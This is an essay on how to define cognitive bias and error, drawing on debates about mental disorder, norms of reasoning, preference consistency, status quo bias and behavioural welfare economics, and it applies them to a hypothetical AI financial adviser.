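### Bad conditions that are not disorders

Spitzer's list of vegetarians and chauvinists also raises a problem for normativism. People think it is bad to be poor, to have no sense of humour or to keep starting destructive relationships, but they do not regard these as illnesses. A normativist has to explain what kind of badness makes something a disorder.

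Cooper's answer relies on medical treatment, but doctors also prescribe contraceptives to healthy people. The philosopher John Harris suggests asking whether emergency room staff would be negligent if they could remedy a condition and did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken literally, this test would require the staff to teach immigrants the local language. Shane Glackin thinks normativists don't need a further fact of this kind. Whether a condition calls for a medical, legal or social response is itself a moral question, and a normativist can answer it by consulting her values again.

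The problem is worse for bias. A swindler who picks lonely victims because they are the easiest to rob is doing something bad, but he is not making a mistake. Following Glackin, a normativist could say that biases are the bad patterns that call for advice, while swindling calls for the police. But when the user books another flight instead of paying into her pension, the adviser has to determine whether her choice calls for advice, and it can't apply this definition without already having that answer.

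### Whether past doctors were wrong

Some normativists also have difficulty saying that Cartwright was wrong. If a disorder is whatever a society judges to be bad, and the free citizens of Louisiana thought it bad for slaves to run away, then Cartwright correctly described a disorder in his society. A naturalist can say that nothing in the runaways had malfunctioned.

A normativist might reply that the slaves were members of that society too, and many of them plainly did not think it bad to escape. But then the diagnosis would depend on how many people were on each side. A better reply is that values can be mistaken. Slavery was wrong in 1851, so a standard that treated obedience to a master as healthy was wrong too, even if every free citizen accepted it. To make this reply, the normativist has to claim that some people esteemed the wrong things, which goes beyond reporting what people esteem.

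The naturalist's answer also has a weakness, which is that it counts the runaways as healthy only if the biology happens to support that conclusion. Suppose biologists discovered that humans had evolved to submit to whoever held power over them, and that this mechanism had failed in the runaways. By Wakefield's definition they would have had a dysfunction, but nobody would have had a good reason to send them back. Knox (2018), in a doctoral thesis, examined several ways of showing once and for all that being gay, a dissident or a runaway slave is not a mental disorder, and found none that succeeded.

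### Whether a disorder must be harmful

Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if it involves both a dysfunction and harm, so neither disapproval nor a biological failure is enough by itself. To show that harm is necessary, he describes people whose internal organs are in mirror-image positions. Some mechanism that normally puts the heart on the left has presumably failed, but the organs work well and the people are healthy.

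Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, denies that anything is dysfunctional in such people and replies that medicine recognises many harmless diseases. Wakefield has a small red dot on his abdomen, a benign growth of blood vessels, and thinks nobody would seriously call it a disorder. Boorse finds such dots in reference books on skin disorders, along with harmless warts. Other diseases do no noticeable harm for years. Pathologists find some emphysema in up to half of all people, but doctors have diagnosed it in only 1.8% of American adults. Boorse would leave harm out of the definition and let people add it when they need a narrower category, such as "harmful disease" or "disease that should be covered by insurance".

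Muckler and Taylor also deny that a disorder has to be harmful. In *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* (2020), Wakefield and Conrad reply that a dysfunction need only typically have harmful effects in standard circumstances, so a tumour still counts as a disorder if a surgeon removes it before it hurts anyone. In an online discussion of their paper, the philosopher Neil Feit thought that their defence largely succeeded. But he worried that if mild or potential harm is enough, Wakefield's theory excludes fewer of the countless trivial dysfunctions it was supposed to exclude.

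Boorse's arrangement seems to fit bias better. Someone who always overestimates the number of sweets in a jar has a bias, even if it never affects her life and nobody disapproves of it.

### Whose values define harm

Wakefield originally defined harm by social values, broadly enough to include all negative conditions. An article in Psychiatric Times objects that this is barely distinguishable from social disapproval. Ballesteros and Batalla (2024), in *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions*, quote Wakefield as later explaining that it would be "absurd" to let the opinions of the day decide what counts as harm. He meant social values that have stood up to deeper argument within a culture.

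Powell and Scarffe proposed in 2019 that a disease is a dysfunction that people "properly" disvalue. Wakefield and Conrad discuss this proposal as a rival to the harm clause in *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?* (2019). Powell and Scarffe appeal to rational justification to decide what is proper. *Whose values? Whose reasons?*, a 2019 commentary on their proposal, argues that this method is less objective than it appears.

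These answers lead to different accounts of 1973. If each person's own judgement defines harm, homosexuality was never a disorder in someone content with it but could be one in someone who hated it. The diagnosis of sexual orientation disturbance was based on the same distinction. Critics asked whether people of colour unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were mentally ill too. A man's distress about being gay may also come from what other people have taught him to think of himself. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, raises a more general difficulty, that what harms people seems to vary between people much more than what counts as a disorder does.

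If society's values define harm, homosexuality might have been a disorder in 1952 and stopped being one as attitudes changed. This is close to how Wakefield explains Spitzer's reasoning. With birth control widespread and overpopulation a concern, people increasingly saw mutual love and satisfaction as the purpose of sexual relationships, and gay couples could achieve these as well as anyone. By the same reasoning, psychiatrists in a country that still put reproduction first could have kept the diagnosis.

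If only correct values count, homosexuality was never a disorder, whatever psychiatrists believed in 1952. Many people would now say this. But those psychiatrists presumably thought their values were correct too, so a doctor who accepts this answer still needs a way to find out whether her own are.

Wakefield and Conrad also require that the harm come directly from the dysfunction, which would exclude the suffering caused by prejudice against gay people. Ballesteros and Batalla contrast that suffering with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, which counts as harmful although much of its harm depends on social life. A different society could reduce the harm in either case, and Wakefield and Conrad admit that their distinction is vague. Boorse argues in *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024) that their test would make homosexuality harmful to all gay people, and that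 Wakefield should drop the harm clause.

A condition that everyone agrees is harmful may still express a value. The philosopher Jean Améry survived Auschwitz and refused the psychiatric diagnosis that doctors usually gave to survivors of the camps. He admitted that his resentment was in some sense disordered, because it tied him to the past and kept him from looking to the future. But he held on to it so that the perpetrators would have to face what they had done. Ballesteros and Batalla argue that a condition like his could be dysfunctional and harmful without being a disorder, because it has moral value. An adviser concerned only with Améry's well-being would have tried to help him move on.

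### Whose approval an adviser would enforce

If a bias is a pattern that people disapprove of, an AI that corrects biases is enforcing somebody's judgments, and its designers would have to decide whose.

An adviser that went by the user's own approval would never have returned a runaway slave. It would treat the journalist's love of food and the donor's gifts as values, since both people endorse them. It could not settle the pension case, because the user approves of saving in January and of travelling in the spring. The adviser would need some reason to favour one of these judgements, such as which of them she would keep on reflection. It would also miss the bias of a gambler who believes that his luck must turn after ten losses, and would let him bet again, because he is happy with this way of thinking.

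If the developer's approval decides what counts as an error, the user's errors depend on who built the adviser. A company that earns fees on pensions has an interest in treating her travel as a failure of self-control, while a company that sells holidays could treat saving as excessive worry about old age. A developer with nothing to sell would still apply one set of tastes to every user. Users might not notice, because "you have a present bias" sounds like a finding of psychology, just as Cartwright's Greek name for running away made the planters' wishes sound like medicine.

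Judging error by public approval would reduce the influence of any one company, but it would leave unpopular minorities exposed, as gay people were in 1952. It would also produce odd results where opinion is divided. Some of the donor's neighbours may admire her, while others think she should spend the money on her own children. If the share of critics rose from 49% to 51%, her giving would be reclassified as a bias, although nothing had changed for her, her children or the families who sleep under the nets.

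A criterion based on public disapproval can pass the content test, because a pollster can count the people who disapprove of something without disapproving of it herself. It fails the selection test, because no fact determines whose disapproval to count. It also does badly on authority, because learning that most people dislike her spending gives the user a reason to keep quiet about it but little reason to stop.

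A normativist can instead define a bias as a pattern that really is bad for the person. This definition openly fails the content test, and facts alone would not favour one account of what is bad for her over another. But it does much better on authority than the biological criteria. If the user's spending really is bad for her, she has a reason to change it, even though she may not care what is typical of women her age or what helped her ancestors have children.

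Both versions do badly on the fit test. The user's mistake about what £50 a month adds up to would still be a mistake if she, the developer and the public all admired her optimism, and even if it helped her by getting her to save.

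## Error as false belief or broken rules of reasoning

Reasoning can be judged by truth, a standard that medicine lacks. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known account of error based on this standard in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that will not get her what she wants. Even then, he thought, the fault is in her judgement and not in the desire.

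This covers many everyday mistakes. Someone who runs for a train that has already left has a false belief. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold has chosen a means that doesn't work, because antibiotics don't kill viruses. If the user books the cheapest flight to save money, but the taxi from a remote airport costs more than she saved, the adviser can tell her so without judging whether the trip is worthwhile.

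Hume's test also gives sensible results for unusual values. The journalist who took up fine dining after his stroke makes no mistake if he knows what the meals cost and what they do to his health. The woman who pays for mosquito nets makes no mistake if the nets reach people who need them. If the nets sat in a warehouse, she would be making a mistake by her own standards and would presumably want to know.

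Hume accepted that this leaves a great deal beyond criticism. He allowed that someone could rationally prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" (quoted in Nebel 2015, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*). The test has a problem with ordinary cases too. In the spring, the user may have all her pension figures right, and booking a flight is an effective way to travel. Her choice is a good means to an enjoyable year but a bad one to a comfortable old age. To call it a mistake, the adviser has to know how much she wants each. That may be a fact about her, but as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, her behaviour alone does not reveal it.

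### Which false beliefs to correct

Everyone has more false beliefs than an adviser could correct. Suppose the user overestimates both the danger of flying and what her savings will be worth when she is seventy. She will probably travel more if the adviser corrects only her belief about flying, and save more if it corrects only her belief about her savings. Everything it tells her is true in either case, but a developer who wanted her to save could get that result just by choosing which belief the adviser corrects.

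The adviser's choice does not make it a matter of values whether the user's beliefs are false, but it does mean that the adviser needs more than a factual test for error to decide what to do. One sensible policy is to start with the beliefs that most affect the user's own plans. This replaces the developer's priorities with the user's, but the adviser then needs to know what her plans are for, which is the point in dispute in the pension case.

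Treating problem gamblers involves judging both that their beliefs about chance are false and that their gambling is bad for them. In *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, the psychologists Elqayam and Evans (2011) report that gamblers often hold false theories about chance, and that teaching problem gamblers probability theory is an effective therapy. They add that the researchers who discovered this had already judged pathological gambling to be bad for people. Anyone can check that the gamblers' theories are false, whatever they think of gambling. But someone who holds the same theories and buys one lottery ticket a year would not be offered therapy, even though he is just as mistaken.

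### Rules for reasoning

Whether a belief is true doesn't settle whether the reasoning behind it was good. A gambler who expects red because black has come up ten times may be right, though he had no good reason to expect it. A traveller who trusts a reliable timetable may miss a train that left early, although she reasoned well. To tell good reasoning from bad, we need rules about what to believe on given evidence, and the usual candidates are the rules of logic and probability theory.

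Some of these rules follow from a concern for truth. If the path gets icy whenever it snows, and it snows, then the path will be icy. This inference is valid because the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. Inferring from an icy path that it had snowed would be a mistake, because a burst pipe could have made the ice.

The rules of probability work similarly for degrees of belief. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her team will win a final that cannot end in a draw, and also 60% sure that it will lose. She should think it fair to pay £6 for a bet that returns £10 if the team wins, and £6 for one that returns £10 if it loses. A bookmaker who sells her both takes £12 and pays out £10 whatever happens. She can see the mistake even if she doesn't care about money, because her probabilities add up to 120% when they should add up to 100%.

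Elqayam and Evans argue that such clear cases are rare in research on reasoning, because several systems of rules often apply to the same task. Their main example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 3 and 7. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. In classical logic, the answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. About 10% of people choose those two cards. Many turn over the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

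The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the common answer. They treated the task as a search for information about whether 3s depend on As, and calculated that people choose the cards likely to be most informative. This reasoning makes sense outside the laboratory. Someone who wants to know whether a restaurant's oysters make people ill should question the few people in town who are ill before the thousands who are well, even though only a healthy oyster-eater could disprove the rule that everyone who eats the oysters gets ill.

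Keith Stanovich and Richard West drew the opposite conclusion from the same task. They found that people of higher cognitive ability were more likely to choose A and 7, and took this as a sign that logic was the right standard. Elqayam and Evans object to both arguments. Oaksford and Chater inferred how people ought to reason from what most people do, while Stanovich and West inferred it from what the most able people do. Experiments can show which theory best describes people's reasoning, but not which group or theory people ought to follow. Stanovich and West later gave up this way of choosing a standard.

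Elqayam and Evans accept some uses of "ought". Telling a driver that she must take the second exit is useful if that exit leads where she wants to go, and facts can show whether it does. They would judge thinking by whether it helps people achieve their goals. This returns us to Hume's means and ends, and to the difficulty of finding out what someone's goals are.

Several psychologists defended the use of norms. *Norms, goals, and the study of thinking* (Nickerson, 2011) agreed that describing how people think is important, but argued that researchers also need norms to investigate and improve it. *From Is to Ought* (Elqayam and Over, 2016) summarises later replies. Jonathan Baron argued that the study of decisions is an applied field, which has to evaluate decisions before it can improve them. He is right that researchers need a standard, but this doesn't establish how to find the right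 one. Oaksford replied that logic and probability are compatible, so nobody has to choose between them.

Vincenzo Crupi and Vittorio Girotto gave a stronger answer, arguing that many apparent disputes about norms are really about how a norm applies to a particular task. On this view, logic and information theory are compatible in the case of Wason's cards. Logic can be used to find the cards that could break the rule, and information theory to find the cards that would teach someone most about a wider pattern. The right choice depends on which cards a participant was trying to find, and that is a fact about the participant. This removes much of the conflict, but psychologists still disagree about whether "the path is icy" implies "if it snows, the path will be icy", so a person who rejects that inference makes an error according to one theory but not another.

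In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never show people's basic ability to reason to be faulty. In his view, the rules of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions about which arguments are good, because theorists build the rules from those intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe people's basic ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions. Cohen concluded that the description and the rules must agree, so people who give wrong answers must be tired, distracted, untrained or misled by the question. He compared reasoning to grammar, where a native speaker can stumble over a sentence but the speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its rules.

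The comparison with grammar is the weak point. Elqayam and Evans note that "I don't know nothing" is correct in African American Vernacular English, because only the speakers' usage could make it wrong. People may have got their rules of probability from intuition too, but they can check those rules against how often things happen. On a European roulette wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so the chance of red is about 48.6%, whether or not the last ten spins were black. If everyone in a town felt strongly that red was due, and still felt so on reflection, red would still come up about 48.6% of the time.

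For beliefs, the criterion does well on the four tests. "Her sum is wrong" and "her probabilities add up to 120%" contain no value terms, so it passes the content test. The selection test is harder, because someone could propose judging beliefs by how much comfort or success they bring. But a person who discovers that a belief is false can't keep believing it just because it is comforting. She may try to forget the evidence, but while she accepts it, she no longer has the belief. So there is a reason, independent of what is good for her, to judge beliefs by truth rather than comfort. Where different rules suit different questions, the facts can still settle which answer is right once someone fixes the question.

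The criterion also fits clear cases of mistaken belief, such as the belief that £50 a month would come to £200,000 and two patients' belief that their reflections were strangers. It also has authority over the believer, because learning that a belief is false gives her a reason to give it up. Evans opposes judging people's rationality by formal norms but still accepts that departures from those norms are errors. He attributes the errors to limited capacity rather than irrationality.

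### Preferences that conflict

Preferences are not true or false, but they can conflict with one another. Suppose the user prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Athens and Athens to Lisbon, and has a ticket to Athens. She pays a travel agent £10 to exchange it for a ticket to Rome, which she prefers. She then pays another £10 to exchange Rome for Lisbon, and another £10 to exchange Lisbon for Athens. She now has the ticket she started with and £30 less. After ten rounds she would have lost £300. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that circular preferences are irrational.

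Few people would lose money this way for long. A traveller who foresaw the loss could refuse the first exchange, even though she preferred Rome to Athens. But she would then be acting against one preference to protect herself from the others, so her preferences would still conflict. The argument also assumes that she would rather keep the £30, which is a safe assumption about most people.

A more serious limit is that the pump does not show which preference is the mistake. Reversing any one of the three would make her consistent, but each reversal would give her a different favourite city: Lisbon if she came to prefer it to Athens, Rome if she came to prefer it to Lisbon, and Athens if she came to prefer it to Rome. An adviser booking her holiday would know that something was wrong with her preferences but could not tell from this which city to choose.

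### How finely to describe an outcome

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer inconsistently by the usual rules. They can be presented as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with the first choice between A and B and the second between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
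| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. So if we ignore tickets 12 to 100, the two choices are the same.

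The standard theory of rational choice assigns a value to each prize, weights it by the prize's chance, and adds the results. Suppose someone values winning nothing at 0 and winning $1 million at 10. On the first eleven tickets, A is worth 110 to her, and B is worth ten times the value of $5 million. If she prefers A to B, $5 million must be worth less than 11 to her, but if she also prefers D to C, it must be worth more than 11, so no value fits both preferences.

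The philosopher John Broome pointed out that the contradiction depends on how we describe the prizes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after giving up a certain million, and might blame herself for years. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 also wins nothing, but she would probably have won nothing anyway. If we treat these as different outcomes, we can give them different values. Suppose $5 million is worth 12, winning nothing is ordinarily worth 0, and winning nothing after giving up a sure million is worth −20. On the first eleven tickets, B is then worth 100, which is less than A's 110, and D is worth 120, which is more than C's 110, so choosing A and D is consistent.

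The same method works for circular preferences. Broome imagines a man called Maurice who prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing would be cowardly. For Maurice, staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. He therefore has preferences among four outcomes, not three, and they are not circular.

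If every difference between outcomes counts, however, a rule of consistency forbids nothing, so someone has to decide which differences may count. Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This makes the rule useful again, but applying it requires judging what is worth caring about, which a value-free criterion was supposed to avoid.

A follower of Hume could answer that the differences that count are those the person cares about. If she would be miserable after losing a guaranteed million, that is a fact about her, whether or not anyone approves of it. This is a good defence of many people who make Allais's choices. But it would also defend someone who said she cared whether a form described 400 people as dying or 200 as saved. To call her choices inconsistent, an adviser has to judge that the wording is not worth caring about when the same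 people live and die. Most people would make this modest judgement without hesitation, but it is still a judgement about what matters.

### Attachment to the status quo

People disagree much more about whether it should matter that something already exists. In one experiment, students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although presumably about half would have preferred the other gift beforehand. Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss this result in *The Reversal Test* but do not treat it as proof of an error, because the students may have become fond of their gifts.

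Fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. The researchers asked two groups, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to power cuts, for example by buying a generator, but it is hard to believe that so many had become fond of the cuts.

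Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational)" preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test for it starts with someone who thinks that raising a certain quantity would have bad results overall. They ask her whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she must think the present level is better than those just above and below it. Usually only a few levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did, and she owes an explanation. If she has none, they suspect status quo bias.

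Their main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence, which many people oppose although they would also oppose lowering it. An adviser could use the test on smaller matters. If the user pays 5% of her salary into a pension and objects to both 4% and 6%, the adviser could ask what is special about 5%. She might have a good answer, for example that her employer matches contributions up to that rate.

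Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason for opposing a change. Evolution may have brought the human heart close to the best size for the body. The United States might lose more than it gained by changing to metric units. A change may also risk large losses for small gains. And people can reasonably decline to favour making everyone four inches taller, since clothes and buildings suit people's current height. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons justifies opposing higher intelligence.

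Bostrom and Ord add a second test because costs and risks are hard to weigh. In this test, a poison in the water is about to reduce everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe treatment would permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. If people would not then damage their brains to prevent the rise, they seem to accept that the higher level is better, even after allowing for the costs and risks of change. Bostrom and Ord conclude that these people have a strong reason to favour the treatment even if there had never been any poison. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the original test needs modifying, that the people it targets have another way to answer it, and that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think.

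Both tests assume that a level isn't better just because it is the present one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected that assumption for valuable things. He held that we have a reason to preserve the ones that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. Nebel, who defends a version of this view, illustrates it with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new children are as admirable as the first, Job has reason to wish he had kept his first children.

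If Cohen is right, someone can oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence because either change would destroy parts of an existing way of life that are worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, since the benefits of the change might still outweigh the loss. Cohen's view also does little to defend the electricity customers, because no one has reason to cherish an unreliable supply. Cohen's defenders disagree about why things should be preserved. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations, and *Warrants to conserve* (2021) criticises several grounds for Cohen's view and offers a more modest one.

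Nebel also asks whether a follower of Hume could condemn attachment to the status quo without judging what is worth preferring. Better information would not always remove it, because people can know all about the alternatives and still prefer what they have. The remaining objection is that such a preference is arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any he will feel on a Tuesday. His indifference seems irrational, and one explanation is that he treats pains differently when there is no real difference between them.

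To make that explanation value-free, someone would have to define arbitrariness without saying what is worth caring about. Nebel tries defining an arbitrary preference as one that depends on artificial categories, such as being either green and first seen before the year 3000 or blue and first seen after it. But a woman whose greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles seems to have just as arbitrary a preference, even though negative charge is as natural a category as any. The definition doesn't make a preference for the status quo arbitrary either, because "what exists now" is no more artificial than "what happens to me". Nebel concludes that people who call this preference arbitrary really mean that nothing about the status quo makes it worth preferring. They may be right, but that is a judgement about what is worth preferring.

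### Bias and genuine norms

Bostrom and Ord include irrationality in their definition of status quo bias, while Nebel leaves it out. Philosophers disagree in the same way about bias in general. Antony (2022) treats a bias as only a tendency, which need not be bad. For example, a bent coin that lands on one side more often is biased, but there is nothing wrong with it.

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) develops a similar account, on which a bias is whatever leads a mind or a machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the human visual system interprets shading as if light came from above. This makes some flat shaded circles on a page look like bumps, but it is usually accurate because the sun is overhead. A scientist can identify such biases without making a value judgement. But the definition includes both helpful and harmful tendencies, and Johnson accepts that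 we need a further theory to tell them apart. An adviser would also need that theory to decide which biases to correct.

Thomas Kelly starts from the harmful cases and, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This explains why people who disagree so often accuse each other of bias, since each judges the other by norms the other does not accept. Johnson objects that some systematic departures do not seem to be biases, such as always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly does not claim to give a strict definition, so he can allow some exceptions.

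The word "genuine" matters more for an adviser. The people Cartwright called ill departed systematically from the planters' norm of obedience, but they were not biased, because nobody had a genuine duty to obey a slaveholder. Kelly's account gives the right answer here only if one already knows which norms are genuine. Knowing whether a norm is genuine is fairly easy when the norm is truth, but much harder when it is a rule about how much to save.

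Kelly also recognises a neutral sense of "bias" for cases like the coin. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker doubts that the word has such a sense, and argues that the distinction does not protect Kelly's account from counterexamples. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every neutral use of the word is a misuse. If Berker is right, an adviser that tells the user she has a present bias is criticising her, and should be able to name the norm she has broken. On Kelly's view, the adviser may only be reporting a tendency, which does not by itself give her a reason to change.

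Some researchers openly choose a norm for ethical reasons. The psychologist Joseph Cesario objected that people who rely on stereotypes in an experiment may not be making an error by the standards of probability. In *How should we understand “bias” as a thick concept in recruitment discrimination studies?*, Seppälä (2022) answers that psychologists may have an ethical reason to call such decisions errors, because they reflect illegal and morally wrong discrimination. Both could be right about the same decision, since Cesario is judging the accuracy of a guess and Seppälä is judging how an employer treats an applicant.

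The four tests give much weaker results for preferences than for beliefs. A bare rule against circular preferences passes the content test, but it forbids nothing until someone decides which outcomes count as the same. Broome's way of deciding uses a value judgement. The selection test is also difficult to pass, because theorists can choose a strict rule that rules out Allais's choices or a looser one that allows them. They could use truth to help choose between rules for beliefs, but they have no similar standard for preferences.

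The consistency standard gives mixed results. Under it, the people who chose a sure $240 together with a risky loss made a mistake if all they wanted was money. The gourmand and the donor rightly count as making no mistake, but so does someone who consistently ignores every pain that will fall on a Tuesday.

Consistency does better than biology on authority. Suppose the user pays £10 each January to lock her spring money into a pension plan, and £10 each spring to take it out for a holiday. She loses £20 a year and gains nothing, so she has a reason to change something. But she could stop the loss either by leaving the money in the plan or by not locking it away, and consistency gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

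## How economists try to recover true preferences from inconsistent choices

Economists need to know which of two conflicting preferences counts because they judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. For more than half a century they could avoid the question. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), lists three premises behind the older practice: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves. Given these premises, economists can infer what makes people better off from what they choose. To learn whether a woman is better off with a salad or a sandwich, an economist only has to learn which she would choose.

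This stops working when her choice depends on something that seems irrelevant to her lunch. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time. An economist who infers welfare from choice would have to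 conclude that whether an apple or a Mars bar next week is better for a worker depends on the time of day she is asked.

Many economists have responded to inconsistent choices with preference purification. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have had without errors of reasoning, and measure her welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, define bad decisions as decisions people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. But Bernheim points out that such definitions easily become circular, because economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

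### Keeping only the choices that agree

In 2007 and 2009, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that starts from choices rather than true preferences. They describe each choice by its options and its "ancillary conditions", such as the wording or the time of day, which may affect the choice but which the economist considers irrelevant to welfare. The economist first drops choices made under suspect conditions, such as those that impair a person's ability to take in information. One option then counts as better than another only if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

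Suppose the user never takes a middle seat on a plane when she could have a window or an aisle, but chooses between window and aisle according to which the airline lists first. The economist can conclude that both are better for her than a middle seat, but he doesn't rank the two. Similarly, if a student would value the mug at $3.12 in one condition and $7.12 in the other, and neither condition is suspect, the economist can conclude that it is worth somewhere between those amounts to her.

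Bernheim shows that this is the only way to rank options that meets three requirements. The ranking must contain no cycles. If a person never chooses one option when another is available, the other must rank higher. And in any choice the economist decided to keep, the chosen option must not rank below another that was available. By the second requirement, the window must rank above the middle seat. By the third, the window can't rank above the aisle, because the user sometimes takes the aisle when she could have the window. Cycles can't arise either. If the traveller who preferred Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Athens and Athens to Lisbon could choose among all three, she would have to pick one. If she picked Athens, she would have chosen it when Rome was available, so Rome would no longer rank above Athens.

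### Misunderstanding the options

Deciding which choices to drop is harder. Bernheim distinguishes judgements about what we want for its own sake from judgements about how to get it, and argues that behavioural economics has cast doubt only on the second kind. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow one. She takes it because she likes bananas more than apples. If she had looked again, she would have taken the apples.

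Her choice is a mistake because it meets two conditions. Her picture of the options conflicted with information she had, which Bernheim calls "characterization failure", and she would have chosen differently if she had understood the options. The second condition matters because if she had liked pears more than apples, she would have picked the right box despite her misunderstanding.

The test also covers American visitors to London who step in front of traffic because they looked only to the left. An economist can establish that a visitor thought the road was clear, and that the same visitor waits at the kerb when he sees a bus coming, without assuming that the visitor wants to live. Like Hume's test, this one relies on whether the person's belief is true, but it also shows what he would have done had he known the truth.

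Bernheim used the idea in an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi. They asked people to value pairs of investments that were equivalent but described differently. For example, one might be $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other $24 in 15 days. The two pay the same to within a few cents. Suppose someone would pay up to $15 for the first and $20 for the second. The difference alone does not prove a mistake, but if she also fails a test on compound interest, the economist has grounds to drop the $15 valuation and keep the $20 one. Her misunderstanding could then cost her at most $5.

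The researchers used such pairs to evaluate financial education. People learned a lot about compound interest, and on average their valuations moved in the right direction. But their decisions did not improve overall, because they responded to the course's motivational parts rather than its substance. Some raised their valuations without reason. An adviser that judged its success by whether people saved more could make the same error on a larger scale.

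Bernheim also applies the test to pensions. He imagines a man who knows little about finance and would save nothing if left alone, but 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. The man doesn't understand the consequences in either case, so the economist disregards both choices. Then an expert explains the figures without recommending anything, and the man decides on 8%. If he could choose only between nothing and 10%, he would take 10%. The economist can conclude that the advertisements are good for him without any opinion about how much people ought to save.

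This is an achievement for a test based on facts, but it doesn't settle the user's case. Suppose she goes through the same figures with the expert, understands them, and still chooses the pension in January and travel in the spring. The economist has no misunderstanding to correct, so he keeps both choices and ranks neither option above the other. Many economists would resolve the conflict by treating her more patient choice as the true one. Bernheim wonders whether these economists are workaholics who think other people should live as they do. He makes an exception for addiction, because there is evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. That evidence is a reason to drop choices made in the presence of those cues, but not every choice that favours the present.

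The same applies to framing. Someone may know that saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die, and still choose differently when the wording changes. Bernheim is strict about such cases. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and they treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistaken. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The tags might have changed shoppers' attention rather than their beliefs.

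The method can still be useful when it leaves some options unranked. Bernheim and two colleagues used it to study default contribution rates for workplace pensions. Many employees behaved as if switching from the default rate would be extremely costly, and economists disagree about whether that cost is real. But only employees who switch bear the cost, and those who did had behaved as if it was fairly small. The welfare estimates were therefore similar whether the researchers counted the cost in full or heavily discounted it.

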